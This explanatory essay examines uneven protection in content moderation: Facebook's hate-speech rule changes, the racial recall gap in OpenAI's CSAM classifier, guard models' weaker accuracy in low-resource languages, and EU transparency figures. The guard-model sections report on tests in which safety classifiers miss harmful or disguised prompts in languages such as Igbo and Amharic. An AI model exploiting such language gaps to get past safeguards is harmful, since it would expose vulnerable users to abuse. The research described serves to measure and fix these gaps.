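In December 2019 the WoW team proposed that the software remove hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. The software would still remove direct threats of violence against anyone, and human moderators would handle whatever users reported. The team hoped to add other vulnerable groups once it had retrained the algorithm.

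Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of global public policy, and other leaders rejected the plan's most substantive parts in February 2020. They thought the team's list was too narrow, because the software would no longer have deleted comments against women or Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object because they regarded hatred of trans people as an expression of opinion. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave only the first reason, saying the full plan would have reduced automatic removals of, for example, claims that women are inferior and contempt for multiracial people. The second example is puzzling, because multiracial people were on the team's list.

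The part Facebook kept had three steps. Engineers scored types of attack by severity, so that "Gay people are disgusting" ranked above "Men are pigs". They labelled contemptuous comments about White people, men and Americans "low-sensitivity". Then they stopped the software from deleting those comments automatically. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that this reduced deletions by roughly 10,000 a day.

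That number is hard to reconcile with the 90%. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta took down 7.4 million hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2024, or about 80,000 a day. If removals in 2020 were near that level, 10,000 was a small part of them. Either the 90% described a narrower set of removals, or Facebook kept removing most insults to White people and men.

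Facebook's decision to leave up comments such as "men are pigs" probably helped Black users whose posts about racism the software had been deleting. Leaving those comments up did not itself catch more slurs, so any benefit to the targets of slurs depended on better detection, and Facebook published nothing that would show such a benefit. People familiar with the project called the result a half-measure. In November 2020, Instagram still removed a post asking followers to "Thank a Black woman for saving our country".

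Facebook wasn't collecting data on whether it removed some groups' posts more than others', according to Dwoskin and colleagues. A year later it announced that it would study the question, MPR News reported in *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021). The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, responded that this was not enough without independent review.

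### Equal rules or equal protection

The basic case for equal rules is that calling a man a pig for being a man insults him for a trait he didn't choose, and Facebook promised in its rule to protect him like anyone else. A company that ranks groups also has to decide which ones to include. The WoW list left out women and Mexicans, although both were targets in the survey's ten worst posts. Facebook largely uses one set of standards for billions of users, and a list that suits the United States may work poorly in a country where other people are at risk.

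Defenders of the change can argue that Facebook was already favouring some groups. Its software could not catch everything, and under the neutral rule it had become good at detecting frequent, mild insults to majorities. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Post that Facebook introduced the bias then, rather than when its researchers tried to correct it.

Part of the argument for treating targets differently is that a filter with equal error rates can still leave one group exposed to more attacks than another. If one group receives 1,000 attacks a day and another 100, a filter that catches 90% of the attacks on each lets through 100 against the first and 10 against the second. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on appeals, split over a similar point in 2025. A majority thought it proper for Meta to consider how hateful posts about migrants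 accumulate, while a minority would have removed the posts in question only if they incited likely and imminent violence.

Severity matters too. Suppose a missed attack does harm *h*, a wrongful removal does harm *c*, and the classifier's score *p* is an accurate probability that the post is an attack. Removal does less expected harm than leaving the post up when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

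If a missed attack and a wrongful removal are equally harmful, a post should be removed when the probability that it is an attack exceeds 0.5. That threshold falls to 0.2 if a missed attack is four times as harmful as a wrongful removal, and rises to 0.8 if it is a quarter as harmful. Applying this principle to everyone therefore gives different thresholds wherever the relative harm differs.

With a lower threshold for posts about Black people, many of the extra false alarms would be posts by Black writers. The survey also can't show how much of the difference in harm comes from the target. Its examples included a picture of a chimpanzee captioned as Michelle Obama and a call for machine guns at the border, which are vile for reasons well beyond whom they name. A fairer comparison would keep the wording fixed and change the group, as Wang and Song did with classifiers. Facebook could also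 have ranked posts only by the kind of attack, with slurs and dehumanising comparisons at the top whoever the target was. This would have avoided a list of favoured groups and probably kept much of the benefit. The dispute would have continued, though, because whether a word is a slur often depends on the history of the people it targets.

Based on the evidence in the two reports, the researchers were right that applying the same rule to every group protected some people better than others. Their case for limiting automatic removal to five groups was weaker. The best argument for what Facebook actually did is that it let people talk about racism with less risk of losing their accounts.

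### The January 2025 rewrite

On January 7, 2025, Meta loosened its hate-speech rules and cut back automated enforcement. The free-speech group FIRE welcomed both changes, along with Meta's argument that users should be able to say what people can say on television or in Congress.

Many of the changes in Meta's current policy, *Hateful Conduct*, apply to every target group. Its change log shows that the company deleted its bans on expressions of hate, such as "I despise", and of dismissal, such as "I don't respect". Some of the contempt for White people and men that Facebook stopped deleting automatically in 2020 therefore presumably no longer violates the policy.

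Other changes lower protection for particular groups. Users may now allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. In theory this covers straight people too, but Meta's stated reason is political and religious discourse about "transgenderism and homosexuality". Users may also argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and may argue the same about gay people on religious grounds. Meta dropped its explicit bans on describing women as household objects and transgender people as "it". Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reported that new guidance for moderators listed a sentence calling transgender people "it" as allowed. Slurs, Holocaust denial and comparisons of Black people to apes are still banned. Meta had not returned to the race-blind rule, which made no exceptions for attacks on minorities.

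The rule about subsets also still exists in a new form. Meta allows even a severe attack if the post doesn't clearly refer to more than half of a group, so a post can attack "lots of" immigrants. The Oversight Board asked Meta to reverse that presumption. Meta declined, saying in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a case page updated in June 2025, that a reversal would restrict legitimate speech.

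The new approach to automation resembles the WoW idea of reserving automatic deletion for the worst content, but Meta now judges severity by the type of violation. Software concentrates on offences such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, while Meta relies more on user reports to act on less serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company also switched off some error-prone systems and raised the thresholds of others. Removals of hateful posts fell to 3.4 million in that quarter, less than half the number a year earlier. Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States, but removing so much less content would have roughly that effect even if the remaining decisions were no more accurate.

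The digital rights group EFF agreed in theory with using less automation but condemned any rule change aimed at enabling hate towards vulnerable people. This distinction seems sensible, because software wrongly deleting posts by minorities doesn't justify allowing more abuse of those groups.

### Who was affected

In the largest study since the change, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. Its researchers used language models to count comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports these counts. It also reports that all comments in the sample rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so a higher count doesn't by itself show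 that a larger share of comments broke the rules.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The number of hateful comments more than quadrupled, but their share of all comments rose by about 70%, and the share that were bullying didn't change. Part of the growth in volume came from Meta's decision to recommend more political content. The models were only about 79% accurate. The increase in the rate of hateful comments is still large enough to take seriously, and it can't come from newly permitted speech, because the researchers applied the current rules to both periods.

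Meta disputes the conclusion. A spokesperson told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025 (*Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, 2026). Both claims could be true, since members of Congress are unusual targets. Prevalence also counts only content that breaks the rules, so it excludes insults that Meta now permits.

Evidence about particular groups is weaker. ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) covers comments to 30 Jewish members of Congress. Antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30, but total comments also rose sharply, and ADL found that the antisemitic share stayed about the same. The jump did not come until February 4, four weeks after Meta's announcement. The members certainly received more abuse, but the study is weak evidence that the new rules made commenters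 more antisemitic or made moderation worse for Jews in particular.

UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) presents a survey by three advocacy groups of about 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people. It found that vulnerable users were censoring themselves. Their experience matters because the new rules reduced their protection most directly, but a survey made up mainly of them can't show whether other users fared better.

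Meta's greater reliance on user reports may matter more than the wording of its rules, because it leaves much of the work of flagging hate speech to the people under attack. In early 2026, ADL researchers reported 253 hateful or extremist accounts and posts through Instagram's ordinary reporting system. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. The reporting system was already failing before Meta began to rely on it more. In a 2024 test, ADL got no response from Facebook or Instagram to any of the antisemitic content it reported as an ordinary user.

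In April 2025 the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* called on Meta to assess how the changes affect LGBTQ people, immigrants and countries outside the West, and to report every six months. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and would consider whether such reporting was feasible.

Meta now publishes overall measures of its mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post. That share is small because nearly all posts are harmless. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for removals on Facebook, so roughly one removal in eleven is a mistake. The headline figures don't separate mistakes by the group a post attacks or by who wrote it, so readers can't use them to assess the complaint that Black users were making in 2017.

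## OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Meta publishes overall error rates for its filters but doesn't split them by group. In November 2026 OpenAI published such a split, by estimated age, race and sex, for a tool with a far more sensitive task, an image classifier that flags suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The figures are in the classifier's model card, which also describes its data, evaluation and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026).

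OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer of its users' images than the company's existing tool, while finding about as many abusive ones. But on a test set, the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) drew attention to this gap in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, eight days after the launch.

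### Known images and new ones

Platforms look for child abuse images in two ways. Hash matching compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety software, explains that this method can't recognise a new image because no fingerprint of it exists yet. A classifier estimates from the image itself how likely it is to be abusive, so it can flag new images.

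Google has estimated that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. Classifiers are still important, because that figure excludes any new images Google misses. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) points out that new images are also the most likely to show a child who is still in danger.

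Hash matching works the same way whatever the child's race, but a classifier's uneven recall can still affect it. An image's hash is added to the list only after someone has found and verified the image. If the classifier misses a new image and nobody reports it, later copies will pass both checks.

François and colleagues describe two ways to build a classifier for new images. Some developers train it on confirmed abuse material. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which spares them from handling illegal images but misses material that doesn't fit those two signals. OpenAI used confirmed material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives platforms' reports, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing, and OpenAI did not train on the test images.

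### Half as many flags

The 48% figure comes from a separate evaluation on user-uploaded images, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new classifier would flag 520 and still find about 100, so mistaken flags would fall from 900 to about 420. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, would be about 19% instead of 10%, which fits OpenAI's estimate that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

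OpenAI reported the number of abusive images found, not recall. It could hardly have calculated recall for real uploads, because that requires knowing how many abusive images users uploaded in total, including those that no tool flagged. That total is known for a labelled test set.

Test sets can make precision look far too good, because precision depends on the base rate and a test set usually contains a far larger share of abusive images than real uploads do. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card includes a warning about this difference.

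Early partners' results varied too. At fal, which hosts AI image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures aren't comparable, because a correct flag may not lead to a ban, and neither shows how much abuse material the classifier missed. A third partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

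### What the racial gap shows

For abusive images like those in the test set, the main signal would miss about 387 of every 1,000 tagged as Black, compared with 97 to 155 in the other groups. The miss rate for Black-tagged images is two and a half to four times that of the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues say that if the test set is representative of real abuse images, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected.

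Chance could exaggerate a gap like this in a small subgroup, but it probably didn't create this one. A rate of 61.3% requires at least 31 images, with 19 caught. If the true recall were 84.5%, a result this low would be very unlikely even with only 31 independent images. But the images may not be independent, because several can come from one case and share a camera and lighting. A few difficult cases could therefore lower the figure for a whole group.

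The racial tags are also rough. They are estimates based on US racial categories, which Rodriguez and colleagues note do not measure physical traits. Random tagging mistakes would make the gap look smaller than it is, because they mix the groups together. If one in ten images tagged as Black belonged to a group with 87% recall, recall on the other nine would be about 58%. Mistakes related to picture quality could make the gap look larger. If taggers tended to tag dim pictures as Black, and the classifier had lower recall on dim pictures of anyone, the gap would partly reflect lighting.

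Age may also explain part of the racial gap, if more of the Black-tagged images showed very young children, because ROOST reports that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children. But age could explain the whole gap only if the imbalance were extreme. For example, if recall were 50% for the youngest children and 90% for the rest, whatever their race, the youngest would have to make up about 72% of the Black-tagged images, compared with about 8% of the images in a group with 87% recall.

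Wang and Song could test this kind of explanation in text by changing only the group named in a sentence. Making paired versions of abuse images would be illegal and unethical, so the best available check is to compare the classifier's accuracy across racial groups on existing images that are similar in type, quality and the child's age. If the gap disappeared in that comparison, Black children would still be less protected wherever uploads had the same mix as the test set, but OpenAI would know to improve how the classifier handles age or picture quality.

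The test set may not have that mix. Its images come from past cases, so somebody had already found them. If earlier tools and investigators tended to miss the same kinds of images that this classifier tends to miss, the test set contains too few of them and the real gap could be wider. The gap could also be narrower, for example if the older cases include a larger share of poor-quality pictures than today's uploads. OpenAI tested photographs and AI-generated images, but not video.

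### Possible causes

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the card's sections on limitations and evaluation explain how wider problems affect the model. For example, the field has no agreed standards, and developers can't handle such sensitive images freely. These problems make any classifier of this kind hard to test and improve, but they don't by themselves explain why this one did so much worse on one racial group.

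An older audit of ordinary image filters may offer a clue. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters for "not safe for work" images, meaning sexual, violent or otherwise offensive ones. Developers had used such filters to clean training data and check Stable Diffusion's output. The researchers ran the three filters on more than 22,000 harmless pictures of people from two public datasets and, as a control, on 11,685 pictures without people.

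One filter wrongly flagged only one control picture, but it wrongly flagged 7.5% of the pictures in one of the datasets of people. Its false alarm rate in that dataset was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men, and most of the pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sports or eating. All three filters flagged women more often than men. The audit also found more false alarms for younger people and people with lighter skin. It did not measure how often the filters missed images they should have caught, because the researchers lacked a properly labelled set of such images.

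The same fault could produce both the result for skin tone and OpenAI's, although the two seem to conflict. A classifier that gives lower scores to pictures of darker-skinned people will raise fewer false alarms on them and also miss more abuse. If OpenAI's classifier does this, it might rank images of Black children correctly but score them too low for the threshold. A lower threshold would then catch many of the missed images but raise more false alarms. If the classifier ranks them poorly, it needs better training. False alarm rates for the same racial groups would help distinguish these explanations. For now the connection is speculative, since the filters in the audit are different models built for a different task.

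A shortage of training examples is another plausible cause. In both of the audit's datasets, only about 11% of the pictures used to compare skin tones showed people with darker skin. Collections of abuse images may have a different mix, but a developer depends on what NCMEC and similar bodies hold and are allowed to share, and can't fill a gap by gathering more pictures from the web.

### Why the average improved anyway

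The 48% drop in flags and the racial gap concern different images. The new classifier finds about as many abusive images as the old tool, so nearly all of the drop must come from harmless images that it no longer flags. The racial gap concerns abusive images, which are a tiny fraction of uploads.

The total number of images found can also stay the same while the tool finds more images of some groups of children and fewer of others. Suppose the existing tool finds 100 abusive images, 10 of them showing children tagged as Black. A replacement could also find 100 images, but with 7 or 13 showing children tagged as Black. The overall result therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's new classifier protects Black children better or worse than its existing tool.

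The same problem can arise when a developer chooses which version of a classifier to launch. Imagine a test set in which 5% of the abusive images are tagged as Black:

| Candidate version | Recall, tagged as Black | Recall, all others | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.3% | 87.0% | 85.7% |
| B | 80.0% | 86.0% | 85.7% |

A developer who insisted on the highest average might even pick A because of a difference in the second decimal place.

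### What human review can repair

OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Reviewers can correct a false alarm before a user loses an account or the police receive a report, but they can't correct a miss because they never see the image. Hiring more reviewers or training them better would make the reports more accurate but wouldn't change the 61.3%.

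Review might even add to the inequality. Rodriguez and colleagues list prioritizing cases as one use of such models. If images of Black children tend to get lower scores, even those the classifier flags could wait longer for a reviewer.

With fewer mistaken flags to review, a platform could spend the time saved on images just below the threshold. Checking unflagged uploads at random would be an impractical way to find the rest. If one upload in 100,000 were abusive and the classifier caught 85% of them, reviewers would have to look through more than 600,000 unflagged pictures, on average, to find a single miss. Most of these would be harmless private pictures. Reports from users and victims can identify some of the missed images, but they often come after the harm that a classifier is supposed to limit.

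### The case for publishing the failures

Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed the model card for making the disparity visible and said OpenAI should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They note that greater transparency has led to less racial bias in other areas of image recognition. They expect similar gaps in competing classifiers, but outsiders cannot check because the other developers publish no model cards.

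This includes tools that platforms already use on a very large scale. Safer, a product of the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, classified more than 3.8 million files as suspected new abuse material in 2025, according to Thorn (2026). That count doesn't show how many of the flags were correct or how much the tool missed. OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier on uploads, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. A platform that rejected OpenAI's new classifier because of the 61.3% would have to choose a rival whose recall for Black children is unknown and could be higher or lower.

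François and colleagues argued for model cards in April 2026, seven months before OpenAI published one. They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, and Thorn's and Google's made up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclose using. With so little competition, sellers have had little reason to publish results. Buyers usually can't find out whether a product was trained on confirmed abuse material or combines nudity and age detection, let alone how often it fails and on whom. As a result, some buyers set their thresholds badly and others give up on the tools.

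François and colleagues argue that a team that knows its classifier is weak on certain images can send more of them to human reviewers. This works if the weakness is on, say, AI-generated images, which OpenAI's classifier marks with a separate signal. It works less well for race, because to send more images of Black children to reviewers, a platform would first have to guess the race of everyone in its users' pictures. That would introduce new errors and seriously intrude on privacy. A platform can add general safeguards, but the developer has to fix most of the problem.

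Some people in the field worry that publishing a detector's weaknesses will help offenders evade it. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a platform shouldn't rely on a single safeguard whose flaws it has to hide. Their argument is convincing for publishing overall recall, which helps offenders little. Figures for particular groups are more sensitive, but without them neither platforms nor the public would have known to ask OpenAI for a fix.

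Developers also hesitate to be the first to publish results, since an imperfect result looks bad when no competitor has published one. François and colleagues propose that trusted bodies such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive results by demographic group and type of content, without handling the images. Such a server would allow rival products to be compared, though the results would depend on the images chosen. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on Britain's police database to perform differently from OpenAI's, and a test built only from NCMEC's cases might favour a model trained on them.

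The praise for OpenAI isn't wholly independent, because Camille François, who co-wrote both articles, is founding president of ROOST, which connected the classifier to its free review software on launch day. Still, she and her colleagues had asked for this kind of disclosure before OpenAI made it, and Rodriguez and colleagues publicised the card's most damaging figure. By launch day, ROOST had announced research led by Rebecca Portnoff into the accuracy of detection tools. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks.

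## Guard models in languages with little training data

Most guard models learn mainly from English examples, and their accuracy often falls sharply in languages such as Igbo, Twi or Amharic. Uneven protection across languages should be easier to find and fix than uneven protection across racial groups, because software can usually identify the language of a message but can only guess a child's race from a picture. By 2023 researchers had found that chatbots also refused harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data. The strongest chatbots have since closed most of that gap, but many of the smaller, cheaper models used as guards have not.

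### Why accuracy falls outside English

A guard model learns to recognise harm from labelled examples, and most languages have very few. It can still work to some extent without them, because models tend to represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, even across languages. Part of what a guard model learns from English threats therefore carries over to Swahili ones. How much carries over depends on how much Swahili text the underlying model learned from.

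Text in languages with little training data is also split into less useful pieces. Language models read text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that occur often in the training data. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in Amharic, which has its own script, may be split into several fragments that mean little on their own. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents, changing only the language of the user's request. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the share of verdicts that changed, beyond ordinary noise, was 1.5 percentage points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. Only guards below 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks, while mid-sized ones tended to block more harmless actions. Frontier models' error rates changed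 by at most about one percentage point. Because Amharic also has little training data, the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from its script.

Developers often make up for missing examples by translating English ones. Translations keep the topics and phrasing of the English originals, so a guard trained on them may never encounter the slang or euphemisms that speakers use. A translated test won't reveal this problem. The smallest version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard trained on translated English data, scored an F1 of 86.1 on an outside test that also relies heavily on translated English prompts. Its developers found it reassuring that their own multilingual test gave the same score, but two translated tests could easily agree because they leave out the same things.

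*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation by having language models write test prompts directly in each of 13 language settings, following local AI regulations. Qwen3Guard's largest version scored 0.85 on the translated prompts that HaloGuard's developers used, but it caught only 44% of BabelSafe's plain harmful prompts and 4% of those disguised as professional or official inquiries. The two tests differ in more than translation, since BabelSafe also uses unfamiliar rules and deliberate disguises, and the pooled results include English.

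Some harms depend on local circumstances that a generic safety policy doesn't cover. Advice to contact your embassy is harmless for most travellers, but it could expose a political asylum seeker to arrest or deportation.

### The same false stories in eight languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested guards on requests for fake news. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found to be false and turned them into 440 templates, such as a request for an article about women being banned from driving in a named city. They filled the templates with names from countries around the world and produced every request in eight languages. The resulting dataset, GlobalLies, gave them 83,660 prompts per language, or 669,280 in all. They ran three generations of Meta's Llama Guard on the whole set. The first flagged at most 5.5% of the prompts in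 any language. The later two did better:

| Language | Flagged by Llama Guard 2 | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| French | 8.3% | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to a new category for defamation. The upgrade helped speakers of every language, but Igbo speakers least. Llama Guard 3 flagged 36.5 percentage points more of the English prompts than its predecessor did, but only 6.7 points more of the Igbo prompts. The gap between the two languages therefore grew from 3.7 points to 33.5, even though neither group lost protection.

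Many of the prompts fit none of the guard's categories, so the low rates in English are not all failures of detection. For example, a false claim that full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration defames nobody in particular. This mismatch can't explain the result for Igbo, because the prompts were the same in every language. Poor translation is also unlikely to explain it, since outside native speakers judged 98.6% of a sample of the translated Igbo names correct.

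The high rates in Urdu and Arabic are harder to interpret because Khan and colleagues didn't run the guards on harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 may recognise misinformation better in Urdu than in English, or it may flag more Urdu requests whether or not they are harmful.

The effect of a weak guard model also depends on the chatbot behind it. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote the requested article more than 97% of the time in Nepali, whichever region the claim concerned. GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in other languages, perhaps because it refuses requests in languages it handles poorly. Compliance also varied with the country in the claim, and in English, Llama 3.3 complied with 65.6% of requests about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini.

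Khan and colleagues also tried using a web search to check each claim before the chatbot wrote anything. This reduced the rate of false articles by up to 53%, but the system also refused many requests for true ones. Its accuracy stayed low in Igbo because the language has little online text to search, a shortage that also weakens the guard.

### Guardrails for asylum seekers

A chatbot operator can write its own safety policy and have another model, called a guardrail, check each answer against it. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (Mozilla.ai, 2026) describes a test of this arrangement for a humanitarian service. The researchers wrote 30 questions, in both English and Farsi, that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask. Three chatbots answered the questions. Three guardrails scored the answers against the same policy, once in English and once in Farsi,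 and a researcher fluent in Farsi also scored them.

One guardrail, FlowJudge, failed to detect a drop in quality from English to Farsi. The human reviewer gave Mistral Small's answers an average of 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi, while FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave them 4.20 and 4.65. FlowJudge also reversed the human reviewer's ranking of the two languages for GPT-4o. An operator relying on FlowJudge's scores would have concluded that Farsi speakers were getting the safer answers.

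Glider, a stricter guardrail, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of 180 answers when the researchers swapped the English policy for the Farsi one. It also criticised answers for names and terms that didn't appear in them, especially when the policy was in Farsi. The third guardrail, which used GPT-5-nano, switched between pass and fail on 10% to 21% of answers, depending on the chatbot.

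The test was small and had only one human reviewer. Glider ran only once, so some of its score changes may be random. FlowJudge changed its score by two points or more on only three of the 180 answers, perhaps just because it gave nearly all of them high scores.

### Misses and false alarms in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. Language models turned the questions into safety policies and wrote conversations that obeyed or broke those policies. Google Translate then produced versions in ten African languages. The table shows F1 scores for some of the 15 models tested.

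| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

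PolyGuard was the only model that did better in African languages than in English, and its English score was low. Accuracy also varied widely among the ten languages, which the averages don't show. In the fully translated version, the models misclassified 24% of conversations in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

PolyGuard and CultureGuard both missed a larger share of violations in English than in African languages. But CultureGuard's F1 was about 20 points higher in English, so its lower miss rate in African languages must have come with many more false alarms. It therefore gives speakers of African languages more protection from harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

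Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, found that guard models both missed harmful prompts and flagged safe ones. They built country-specific scenarios, each with two safe and two unsafe prompts. Native speakers labeled the prompts and checked their translations into ten African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harm, and the other guards erred mostly by flagging safe prompts. Nearly half the guards had an F1 of about 53% or less, hardly better than guessing, since half the prompts were safe. Commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds.

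A chatbot's own answers can look safer in these languages than they are. Azime and colleagues found many replies that failed to help with a harmful request only because they were garbled or incomplete. A test that counts only whether the user got help would record these as successful refusals, and the apparent safety could disappear once the model learned to write the language better. For handling risk, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in African languages and 98.8 in English, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Another OpenAI model judged the answers and may have favoured Luna, but that could hardly explain such a large difference between the two models.

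### What platforms must disclose in Europe

Researchers have to build tests like these because companies rarely publish errors by language. The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of them to do so. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Article 15 makes providers report the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and Article 42 requires a breakdown by official language. Article 42 applies to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms report twice a year, and their first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

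Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked that first round for eight social networks. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, which are a poor substitute for figures by language in a country like Belgium, which has three official languages. Pinterest gave no breakdown. The study describes LinkedIn's figures as split by language in one place and by country in another.

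Even the overall figures aren't comparable, because the companies evidently calculated them on different kinds of content. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of posts, they determine what share of those posts broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The numerator is the overall error rate, and the denominator is the number of misses and false alarms per post that broke the rules. For TikTok, the result is 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%.

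| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about three-quarters |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about three-quarters |
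| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100% |

Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample of ordinary posts, most of which are harmless. TikTok's are consistent with a set of posts already flagged as suspicious, where high recall is much easier to achieve. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts. Facebook would rank near the bottom on recall, possibly because it chose the harder and more informative calculation.

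The official template may have contributed to the confusion. Companies use it to report the accuracy, precision and recall of "automatically removed content", but recall also depends on harmful content that the software did not remove. Each company therefore has to decide which other posts to count.

A breakdown by language can also hide the errors that matter most if it combines all types of violation. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software removed 19.3 million posts and other items of ordinary content in the EU in the first half of 2025. More than half were spam, and only 453,083, or 2.3%, were hateful conduct. Suppose the mix were the same in German and Maltese, and every automated hate-speech removal were correct in German and wrong in Maltese. If everything else were equal, overall precision in the two languages would differ by only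 2.3 points. A useful comparison of a large and a small language would need separate figures for each type of violation. It would also need the number of posts behind each figure, because a small language may have too few for a reliable estimate.

The list of 24 languages also leaves out Arabic and Russian, which many EU residents speak. Outside the EU, Meta publishes only broader figures. Meta's reported worldwide precision for the first half of 2026 is about five points below its EU figures for late 2025 on both Facebook and Instagram. The worldwide figures may count different decisions, so the difference doesn't prove that moderation is less accurate elsewhere.

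### Translation, local data and larger models

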